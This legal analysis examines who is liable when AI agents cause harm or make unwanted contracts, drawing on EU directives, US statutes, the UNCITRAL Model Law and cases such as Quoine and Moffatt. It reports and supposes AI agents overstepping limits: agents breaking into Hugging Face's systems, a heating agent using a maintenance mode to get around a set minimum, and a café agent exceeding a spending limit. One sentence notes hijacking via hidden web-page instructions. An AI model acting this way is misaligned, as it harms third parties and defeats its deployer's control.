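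They admitted that companies might use the status to avoid liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and suggested withholding it in such cases. That is a large concession, since people can be killed in these cases. They also expected a period of legal uncertainty and proposed trying the idea first in a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting for testing new rules.

### The liability rules that did not arrive

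The Commission did not adopt Parliament's draft regulation. In 2022 it proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault liability but made fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, the EESC supported the proposal because it would improve victims' rights, but worried that judges and companies would interpret it differently.

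The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, had already become law, but the EU has no general rule making the operators of AI systems liable. Critics of electronic personality had argued that the law could hold existing people responsible instead. Their view on personality prevailed, but the EU still lacks much of the law needed to hold those people responsible.

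Incidents with AI agents revived the issue in 2026. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in a debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems.

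Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, shares Kokalari's view. But the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who drafted the 2020 resolution, is among those who see gaps in the law, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, who was interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

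The two sides are partly talking about different things. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the companies that develop the most capable models and can fine them, which helps with deterrence and getting an explanation. But a fine does not go to the person who was harmed, so the Act does little for someone seeking compensation. Neither side in Stanciuc's account of the debate asked for AI agents to become legal persons. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which matters for cases like the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which came from a company's own test before any customer was involved.

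## Who pays if an AI agent is property or a product?

Neither the EU nor any US state treats AI agents as legal persons. In law they are things, and the usual defendants are the deployer and the developer. Ownership matters less for AI agents than for dogs or vans, because many deployers subscribe to a model that runs on the developer's computers.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to cut the heating bill of a flat that is empty in winter. He sets a minimum of 12 degrees, and the agent keeps to it for two years. Then, in a cold January, the agent finds and switches on a thermostat maintenance mode that ignores the minimum. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the piano of the woman downstairs, who has no contract with anyone involved. She can argue that someone was careless, that someone is strictly liable for the agent, or that the agent was a defective product.

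### Carelessness

Negligence is the main form of fault liability in English-speaking countries. The neighbour must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused damage of a reasonably foreseeable kind. She would have a good case against a landlord who set no minimum temperature, since anyone who lets flats knows that pipes freeze. But this landlord has a decent defence, because he chose a reputable product, set a minimum, saw it work for two winters and had never heard of the maintenance mode. If the court accepts that a reasonable landlord would have done no more, she will recover nothing from him.

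The developer may have an equally good defence. The claimant would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, such as testing the agent on that make of thermostat, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. The developer will also argue that the landlord should have checked the flat during a cold spell, and the landlord will reply that he bought the agent to avoid having to check.

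Whether someone was careless can depend heavily on how broadly a court describes the risk. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that regular visits to the flat would cost €200 a winter, that the chance of the agent using the maintenance mode was 1 in 10,000, and that a flood would cost €20,000. P × L is then only €2, so skipping the visits was not careless. But the visits would also catch other mistakes by an unsupervised agent. If it could go wrong in 500 ways, each as likely and as costly as the flood, the expected loss is €1,000 and skipping the visits was careless.

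The broader description seems right, because the benefit of a precaution includes all the harm it prevents. It is also getting easier to support with evidence. After reports such as Anthropic's in October 2026, a deployer can hardly claim that nobody expects AI agents to do things they were not asked to do. But nobody knows whether the agent could go wrong in 500 ways or 50. If the number is 50, the expected loss falls to €100 and the landlord wins.

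Even a negligence rule that works well gives a careful deployer no reason to use AI agents less. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that, for accidents in general, people who pay only when they are careless will take care but ignore the harm that remains. Making them pay for every accident also gives them a reason to consider whether the activity is worth it. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) apply this kind of economic analysis to AI in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*. They expect people to keep some control over AI systems for the foreseeable future, so they want liability rules that give those people good reasons to prevent accidents.

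### Animals and explosives

A dog is property that acts on its own, so the rules on animals are an obvious precedent for AI agents, though they vary a good deal. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, strictly liable, but the keeper of a dog or a horse is liable mainly for harm caused by dangerous characteristics they knew about. In Germany, section 833 of the Civil Code makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable but lets the keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer's dog, avoid liability by proving proper care.

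If legislatures extended these rules to AI agents, the neighbour might still not get paid. The heating agent resembles a working animal because the landlord uses it in his business, so under the German rule he could avoid liability by proving he was careful. Under the English rule for dogs, he would avoid it because he did not know the agent got around limits. To be paid, she would need a rule like the one for tigers or for German pets.

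AI agents are comparable to animals in the respects that matter most for the responsibility gap. A dog and an AI agent both act without instructions for each step, and in both cases the keeper gets the benefit and decides what precautions to take. The law has long been able to deal with unpredictable property. A tiger's owner, for example, is liable for a mauling whether or not he foresaw which visitor it would attack.

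The analogy with animals fails when we ask who is in control. A developer can change every copy of an AI agent with one update, while a breeder cannot retrain a dog after selling it. A rule that made only the keeper liable would therefore miss the party that often has the most control. The dispositions of a species are also stable and familiar, while the same AI model may be harmless when it sorts photographs and dangerous when it runs a payroll. And because animals mostly do physical harm, the rules on liability for them developed around physical damage, whereas an AI agent can cause purely financial loss, for example by ordering goods that nobody wanted.

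The English rule about known dangers might work better for software than for dogs. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a published incident could put every deployer of that model on notice, whereas one dog's behaviour is little evidence of how another will behave. One proposal would go further and classify AI agents much as medieval law classified dogs.

Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, such an activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use. AI agents carry some risk that care cannot remove, but tasks such as adjusting a thermostat do not create a highly significant risk, and AI agents are becoming common. Running an explosives factory would probably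 qualify, whether or not an AI agent ran it.

### Software becomes a product

The most important new rules are in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, but a correction has since moved it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so an AI agent released in November 2026 would start out under them. But a substantially modified product counts as new, whether the change comes from an update or from the system's own continuous learning, so a major upgrade in 2027 would probably bring the agent under the new rules.

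Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product. The European Union has now settled that it is, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Information is still not a product, which matters for language models because they produce a great deal of it. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If an AI agent had only advised the landlord to use the maintenance mode, its developer might rely on this exclusion, but that would be much harder when the agent changed the setting itself.

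A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes, even if it didn't train the model. The company that trained the model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The neighbour could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

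The model's developer, however, could avoid liability, as any component manufacturer can, by proving that the design of the finished product caused the defect. The seller's standing instructions to the model, for example to save as much money as possible, are arguably part of that design, so developers will often blame the instructions, while sellers will blame the model. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the neighbour can sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

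The landlord is not a manufacturer, because he only uses the agent. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the similar example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes under the ordinary rules. It is less clear whether deployers who build their own AI agents are manufacturers. Januschewsky, who builds software for a small Austrian business, assumes that home-made tools fall outside the new rules if nobody else uses them. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product "for their own use", and the rules also apply to products that a business puts into service without selling them. A landlord who built the heating agent himself with a coding assistant might therefore be its manufacturer. The same reasoning could extend the rules to some of the internal tests that van Sparrentak wanted a liability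 law to cover.

### Defects that appear after the sale

Article 7 keeps the old test of whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and adds that it must be as safe as the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, the product's ability to keep learning and the other products it connects to. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the terms of service about possible mistakes will not protect the seller.

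The European Union comes close to answering Matthias directly in recital 32. If a company designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, the company should still have to pay for the harm that behaviour causes. Taken literally, this would make the company strictly liable for such harm. But recitals guide courts without binding them, and under Article 7 the ability to learn is only one of several circumstances courts consider. The neighbour still has to convince the court that the agent was unsafe.

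Parliament worried in 2017 that a claimant would have to prove that a learning robot was already defective when it left the manufacturer. Under the new rules, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later, unless the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It has control as long as it can supply updates, as the developer of a cloud-based agent ordinarily can. The defence may still be available for models that anyone can download and alter. Free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially falls outside the directive.

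If a third party exploits a weakness in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. This matters for AI agents because an outsider can hijack one by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

### Proving the defect

The neighbour has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but European Union law makes this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as a log of what the agent did that night, in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

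Another presumption seems to have been written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely, and the court then presumes it. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

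All this helps more with finding out what happened than with deciding what counts as a defect. In the heating case, the log may record exactly what the agent did and when. The dispute is then about whether an agent that does this is less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is a matter of judgment that can't be settled from the log.

Manufacturers also have a state-of-the-art defence, which applies if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under their control. As with negligence, the result depends on how broadly the defect is described. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this agent would use this maintenance mode, but developers know that AI agents may get around limits and can test for it. The broader description fits the directive better, because a defect is a lack of safety rather than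 a particular accident. The developer of a cloud-based agent also keeps control of it after release, so what researchers discover during that time counts too.

Member states can restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The neighbour's chances could therefore depend on whether she lives in Finland or Germany.

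### The losses that count

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for losses that follow from death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Neither a contract nor national law can cap what the manufacturer owes them, whereas Parliament's 2020 plan would have capped what operators owed. The €500 minimum for property damage has also gone, as Januschewsky points out. The table applies these rules to losses the heating agent might cause, assuming the court finds it defective.

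| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's piano | Yes, even if she also gives lessons on it |
| Her wages after she slips on the wet stairs and breaks a wrist | Yes, because they follow from an injury |
| Family photographs on her ruined computer | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge |
| Client files on the same computer | No, because she uses them for work |
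| Instruments belonging to a music school, run as a company, on the ground floor | No, because a company cannot claim |
| €3,000 that the agent overpays a plumber | No, because this is pure economic loss |

The last row is probably the most important for AI agents. Most of them handle orders, bookings, payments and messages, so their mistakes are more likely to cost people money than to damage property. The European Union deliberately left out pure economic loss, along with breaches of privacy and discrimination, though victims can still claim for these under other laws, which vary by country. English and German courts seldom award damages for purely financial harm caused by carelessness, while French courts are more willing to.

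On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA. These customers could seek compensation from the agent's seller, but their contract may limit what the seller owes. The directive bans such limits only for losses it covers.

### How far the member states have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reports that the Austrian justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October, but the government had not introduced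 a bill by 4 December.

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a country's delay in implementing it matters to victims. Until then, the neighbour would have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If that failed, she might have a claim against the state for its delay.

Countries are not supposed to be stricter or more lenient than the directive, apart from a few permitted choices, but some differences are already visible. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumptions, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. Faegre Drinker warns in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) of forum shopping, in which claimants sue wherever the rules suit them best. Nicolas (2026) observes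 in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that only the first judgments will show when a software error leads to damages.

### Products and autonomy in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, with no federal equivalent of the directive. Under the Restatement, a product is normally a tangible thing, and other items count only if they are distributed and used enough like tangible things. Software companies have therefore often argued that they provide a service.

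The best-known AI ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on its app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The ruling carries limited weight as precedent because a trial court made it at an early stage and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

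This distinction works better for AI agents than for chatbots, because an action like switching on a maintenance mode expresses no idea. The false tip in Philadelphia is harder to classify because the harmful act was a piece of writing. A claimant would have a stronger argument in objecting that the agent could submit forms on live websites unsupervised than in objecting to what it wrote.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between the carelessness and the harm. AB 316 prevents defendants from presenting the AI as that other person. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the law as rejecting the idea that AI autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

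But AB 316 does not give victims a new claim. The neighbour would still have to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for liability, and the defendants would keep all their other defences. They could dispute causation, for example by showing that the pipes had cracked before the agent adjusted the thermostat. They could also argue comparative fault, which means that another party should bear part of the loss.

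The most important question AB 316 leaves open is foreseeability. The landlord cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but he can still argue that no reasonable landlord would have foreseen what it did, and much the same evidence would support both arguments. Barring the first argument makes no difference to a deployer who took reasonable care, because he could avoid liability without it.

Two proposals from members of Congress would go further, though neither is law. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they sue an AI developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,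 2026). The SAFE AI Act is more interesting for the heating case because liability would depend on whether an action was unintended, not on whether a product was defective.

### When nothing is broken

The main criticism of the product route is that "defect" fits badly when an AI agent works as designed and still does harm. The concept is easiest to apply to products like kettles. If one kettle in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked handle, a court can compare it with the other 9,999. A court can't make that comparison with the heating agent, because every copy is the same. The copy that did harm was finding savings, as its developer designed all of them to do.

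American lawyers would treat this as a question of design, and in many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The neighbour can point to the ordinary software around the model, even though she cannot say which of the model's numerical weights should have been different. For example, the seller could have used that software to block the maintenance mode, or to make the agent ask the landlord before it used an unfamiliar setting. The missing age check in *Garcia* was a design choice of this kind.

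That answers a good part of the criticism, but it can be applied too broadly. After almost any accident, someone can think of a restriction that would have prevented it, and an agent with all of those restrictions would be as useless as Matthias's diagnostic system would be if an expert had to check every result.

The EU's test avoids part of the difficulty because it depends on whether the product is safe, not whether it works as its maker designed it to. Courts still need something to compare the agent with. Suppose heating agents flood 1 flat in 10,000 each winter, and human caretakers flood 5 in 10,000. If a court judges the agent by its overall record, it will find the agent safer than the people it replaces, and the neighbour may get nothing. If the court judges the single act, it will find that the agent did something no careful caretaker would have done, and the manufacturer pays,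 even though its product prevents four out of five floods.

Judging the single act seems better. The neighbour would then be no worse off than if a careless caretaker had flooded her flat, which is roughly what Parliament wanted in 2017. This approach would not ruin the makers of safe products either. If an agent floods one flat in 10,000 each winter, at €20,000 a flood, the manufacturer's cost is €2 per flat, which it can add to the price. An agent that flooded 50 flats in 10,000 would cost €100 per flat, and the landlord might decide to hire a caretaker instead. The drawback is that the court would mainly be asking whether the agent behaved as a careful person would, as it might ask about an employee, rather than whether the product was defective.

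Some scholars would therefore drop the defect requirement from developers' strict liability, a suggestion Li and colleagues attribute to the German law professor Gerald Spindler. The law would then need another way to keep developers from paying for everything people do with their models. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would limit liability to unintended actions, which works well when the agent switches on a maintenance mode that nobody mentioned. But if the landlord had told it to keep the flat at 2 degrees and the pipes had frozen in an outside wall, the flood would have been unintended even though the agent did exactly what he intended.

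## When do an AI agent's deals and statements bind its deployer?

Accountability is easier to settle for contracts than for harm to strangers. The neighbour with the ruined piano never chose to deal with the landlord or his heating agent, so a court has to find a reason why someone owes her money. A shop that takes an order from an AI agent chose to sell, and usually has to establish only who the other party is. Legislatures began to settle that question in the 1990s, when companies' computers were already ordering stock from one another. They treated the computer as an instrument, so an automated order counts as the order of whoever uses the machine. It is harder to decide whether deployers are bound by orders and promises they never wanted.

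### Electronic agents in American law

The main American statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. This definition covers AI agents that shop, though an electronic agent is a tool, not an agent in the legal sense. The drafters wrote in their official comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

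Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. Trellis' *Automated transaction* reproduces Ohio's version, which also covers a human dealing with a machine. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' examples include a computer programmed to order goods when stock runs low. So if the landlord's heating agent buys a $90 valve on its own, the landlord owes $90. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act stops a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

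Section 10 of the uniform act deals with errors. Suppose a woman orders roses from a florist's automated website and types 100 instead of 10. She can escape the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she tells the florist promptly once she notices, follows reasonable instructions for returning the roses, and has not benefited from them. The florist cannot exclude this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by asking customers to confirm their orders.

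The New South Wales Parliament considered a similar right for people who make an input error when dealing with another party's automated system. Both rules protect a person who makes a mistake while using someone else's system, so the woman probably cannot use them if her own AI agent mistakenly orders 100 roses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the uniform act to mistaken purchases by AI agents, but the act mostly leaves this kind of mistake to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

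Another part of section 10 may be more useful to businesses. It applies when both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors but only one followed it. The side that followed it can avoid being bound by an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. For example, a restaurant and its florist could agree to check a confirmation code for any order above $500. If the restaurant's AI agent sends the code with a mistaken order and the florist ignores a mismatch, the restaurant can avoid being bound by the mistake.

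### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can enact. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as many AI agents do.

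Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Based on these factors, the person will usually be the deployer rather than the company whose computers run the model, though the deployer may have a claim against that company under other law. A deployer cannot disown an action merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

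Article 7 only identifies the person behind an action. Whether that person has to perform the contract depends on other law, including article 8 in countries that adopt it. Article 8 is optional, because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law could already deal with unexpected actions and feared that a special rule would interfere with it. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

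- the deployer could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

Suppose a hotel's AI agent offers a couple the ballroom for €9 instead of €9,000. Both conditions are probably met, so the couple can't insist on the price. If the agent offers the ballroom for €7,500, the couple may reasonably think the hotel is giving them a discount, so the hotel has to honour the offer.

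The first condition could become harder to meet as people get used to AI agents making mistakes. As with negligence, much depends on how broadly a court describes what happened. Any hotel manager in 2026 should expect an AI agent to get a price wrong occasionally, but few would expect this agent to let the ballroom for €9. The guide's reference to the circumstances of "the particular action" supports the narrower description.

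The second condition depends on what the other party knew, but often nobody on that side is watching either. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for deciding what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it, but left the matter to judges. Singapore's highest court had already dealt with the question.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) arose from an error at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine's own trading program made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to this program, which then lost access to prices on other exchanges. Over the following days, the number of offers on Quoine's exchange fell.

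B2C2, a trading firm, also used a program there. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price for when there were too few offers to calculate from: 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when an ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market price.

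Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because no human on either side had known about the trades until they were over.

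Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on this point, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). They looked to the programmer's knowledge, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer built it to do. They considered what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. A programmer who later discovers a flaw in the market and leaves the program running to exploit it is therefore not protected by having been unaware of the flaw at the start.

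The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such people. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority accepted this finding. Both programs had produced the prices they were designed to produce. The customers were wrong only in assuming that the exchange would work properly, and the majority held that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

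Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, believed the court should ask what Boonen or anyone in his position would have thought on seeing the trades and the state of the market. The morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought this showed only what he knew after the contracts existed. Mance thought it showed that any trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades because that would not have harmed B2C2 or anyone else.

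The majority's approach has the advantage of certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, so undoing a deal with hindsight can cause trouble for people outside it. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a deal if an innocent third party would suffer.

But the majority framed its test for deterministic programs, and it works poorly for AI agents. Suppose a buyer offers a shop €9,000 for a €900 laptop. The shop's AI agent writes in its log that the buyer has probably typed an extra zero, then accepts the offer. No programmer planned this, and the shop's owner is asleep. If only human knowledge counts, the shop keeps the extra €8,100. Yet the buyer could have escaped the deal if a human clerk had written the same note. Mance's test gives the better result because it does not require a person to have been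 monitoring the sale.

Article 8 of the Model Law would probably help this buyer too, if he had used his own AI agent to make the offer. It requires only that the shop should have known, not that it acted unconscionably. A court would still have to decide whether a reasonable shopkeeper would have read the log.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt got no refund.

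Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". Air Canada had not explained the argument, and it would have been strange even if made about a human employee, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

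The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, a form of fault liability for careless statements. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02.

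The ruling does not make companies liable for everything their AI tells people, although one or two of Rivers's sentences support that reading. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might not be liable for a rare false answer. How much testing would be enough is unclear, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. As a small-claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

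*Moffatt* still matters for losses that product liability doesn't cover. Moffatt's loss was purely economic. Courts are reluctant to compensate such losses, but careless statements are one of the main exceptions. The customer's reliance must be reasonable, so Moffatt would probably have got nothing for relying on a chatbot's promise of free flights for life.

### One mistaken order

Agency law has a similar limit for contracts. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal has to honour what a legal agent does if the principal led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to do it. Suppose a shop owner privately tells her manager never to spend more than €500. A supplier who doesn't know this can still hold her to a €600 order, because she made him manager and managers normally place such orders. But she isn't bound if he buys a yacht in the shop's name, because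 shop managers don't normally do that.

An AI agent is not a legal agent, because it cannot agree to act for anyone, but courts could apply the rule of apparent authority by analogy. UNCITRAL left agency law in place alongside its Model Law. In *Quoine*, Mance briefly questioned whether the exchange had "ostensible authority" (another term for apparent authority) to sell bitcoin that one of its customers did not have, but neither side had explored the point.

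The instrument view and apparent authority often, but not always, lead to the same result. Suppose a café's AI agent has ordered 20 kg of coffee from a wholesaler every Monday for a year, at €15 a kilo. The owner has told the agent never to spend more than €500. One Monday the agent misreads a stock file and orders 2,000 kg, nearly two years' supply, for €30,000. The wholesaler's software accepts the order automatically.

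On a strict instrument view, the order is the café's, as if the owner had typed it herself. She owes €30,000 unless she has a defence of mistake, and under the majority's approach in *Quoine* she might not, because nobody at the wholesaler knew about the order. Under apparent authority, the wholesaler has to show that the owner led it to believe the agent could place such an order. A year of small orders suggests that the agent could buy coffee in the quantities a café needs, but not 2,000 kg. The table compares this order with some variations.

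| The AI agent's order | Instrument view | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| 40 kg for €600, above a limit the wholesaler does not know about | The café pays | The café pays |
| 40 kg for €600, after the owner has told the wholesaler about the limit | The café pays, unless the law of mistake helps | The café does not pay |
| 2,000 kg, after a year of small orders | The café pays, unless the law of mistake helps | The café does not pay |
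| 2,000 kg as a first order, from a new customer with a business account | The café pays | The café probably pays, since the wholesaler had no reason for doubt |

Apparent authority gives the wholesaler a reason to check strange orders, which is easy because its software could hold any order ten times larger than usual. The disadvantage is that the wholesaler can't get compensation from an AI agent, which has no money, whereas a human who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the other side himself. If the wholesaler has already roasted the coffee, it bears the loss, even though the café chose the agent and could have set a spending limit that the software enforced.

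The instrument view with an exception like article 8 seems the better rule. Deployers would pay for their AI agents' ordinary mistakes, which they are best placed to reduce, and the loss would shift to the other side only when it had a clear warning. For the 2,000 kg order, this gives the same result as apparent authority, because the wholesaler should have known something was wrong.

### Terms that move the loss

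The parties' contract often decides the matter before any of these rules apply. Under Articles 7 and 8 of the Model Law, the parties' agreement takes priority. A clear term could also have settled *Quoine*. The exchange had posted a risk statement on its website allowing it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of its contract with B2C2. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026) is a working draft of these terms.

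Consumers usually have to accept the terms a company offers. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported in late November that two other American banks, Citi and Bank of America, had issued warnings similar to the one JPMorgan Chase gave in October. JPMorgan Chase has also moved to stop outside AI agents from operating directly in customers' accounts, as Faridi reported in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that unrestricted access would put customers and the bank at risk.

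The *Terms of use* for JPMorgan Chase's website largely support these reports. They make anyone who uses an AI agent on the bank's systems responsible for errors that result if the agent misinterprets instructions, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The last phrase comes from agency law, but the clause applies a strict form of the instrument view. Under apparent authority, a customer could argue that the bank should have noticed a payment far outside the agent's usual pattern, but the clause makes no exception for such cases. Yet the terms also require AI agents to identify themselves and label their traffic, so the bank should often know that it is dealing with one.

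The terms are less sweeping than the reports might suggest. Any other agreement between the customer and the bank takes precedence over them, and they preserve the bank's duties to clients under applicable law. For example, the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, and a bank cannot make consumers waive that limit.

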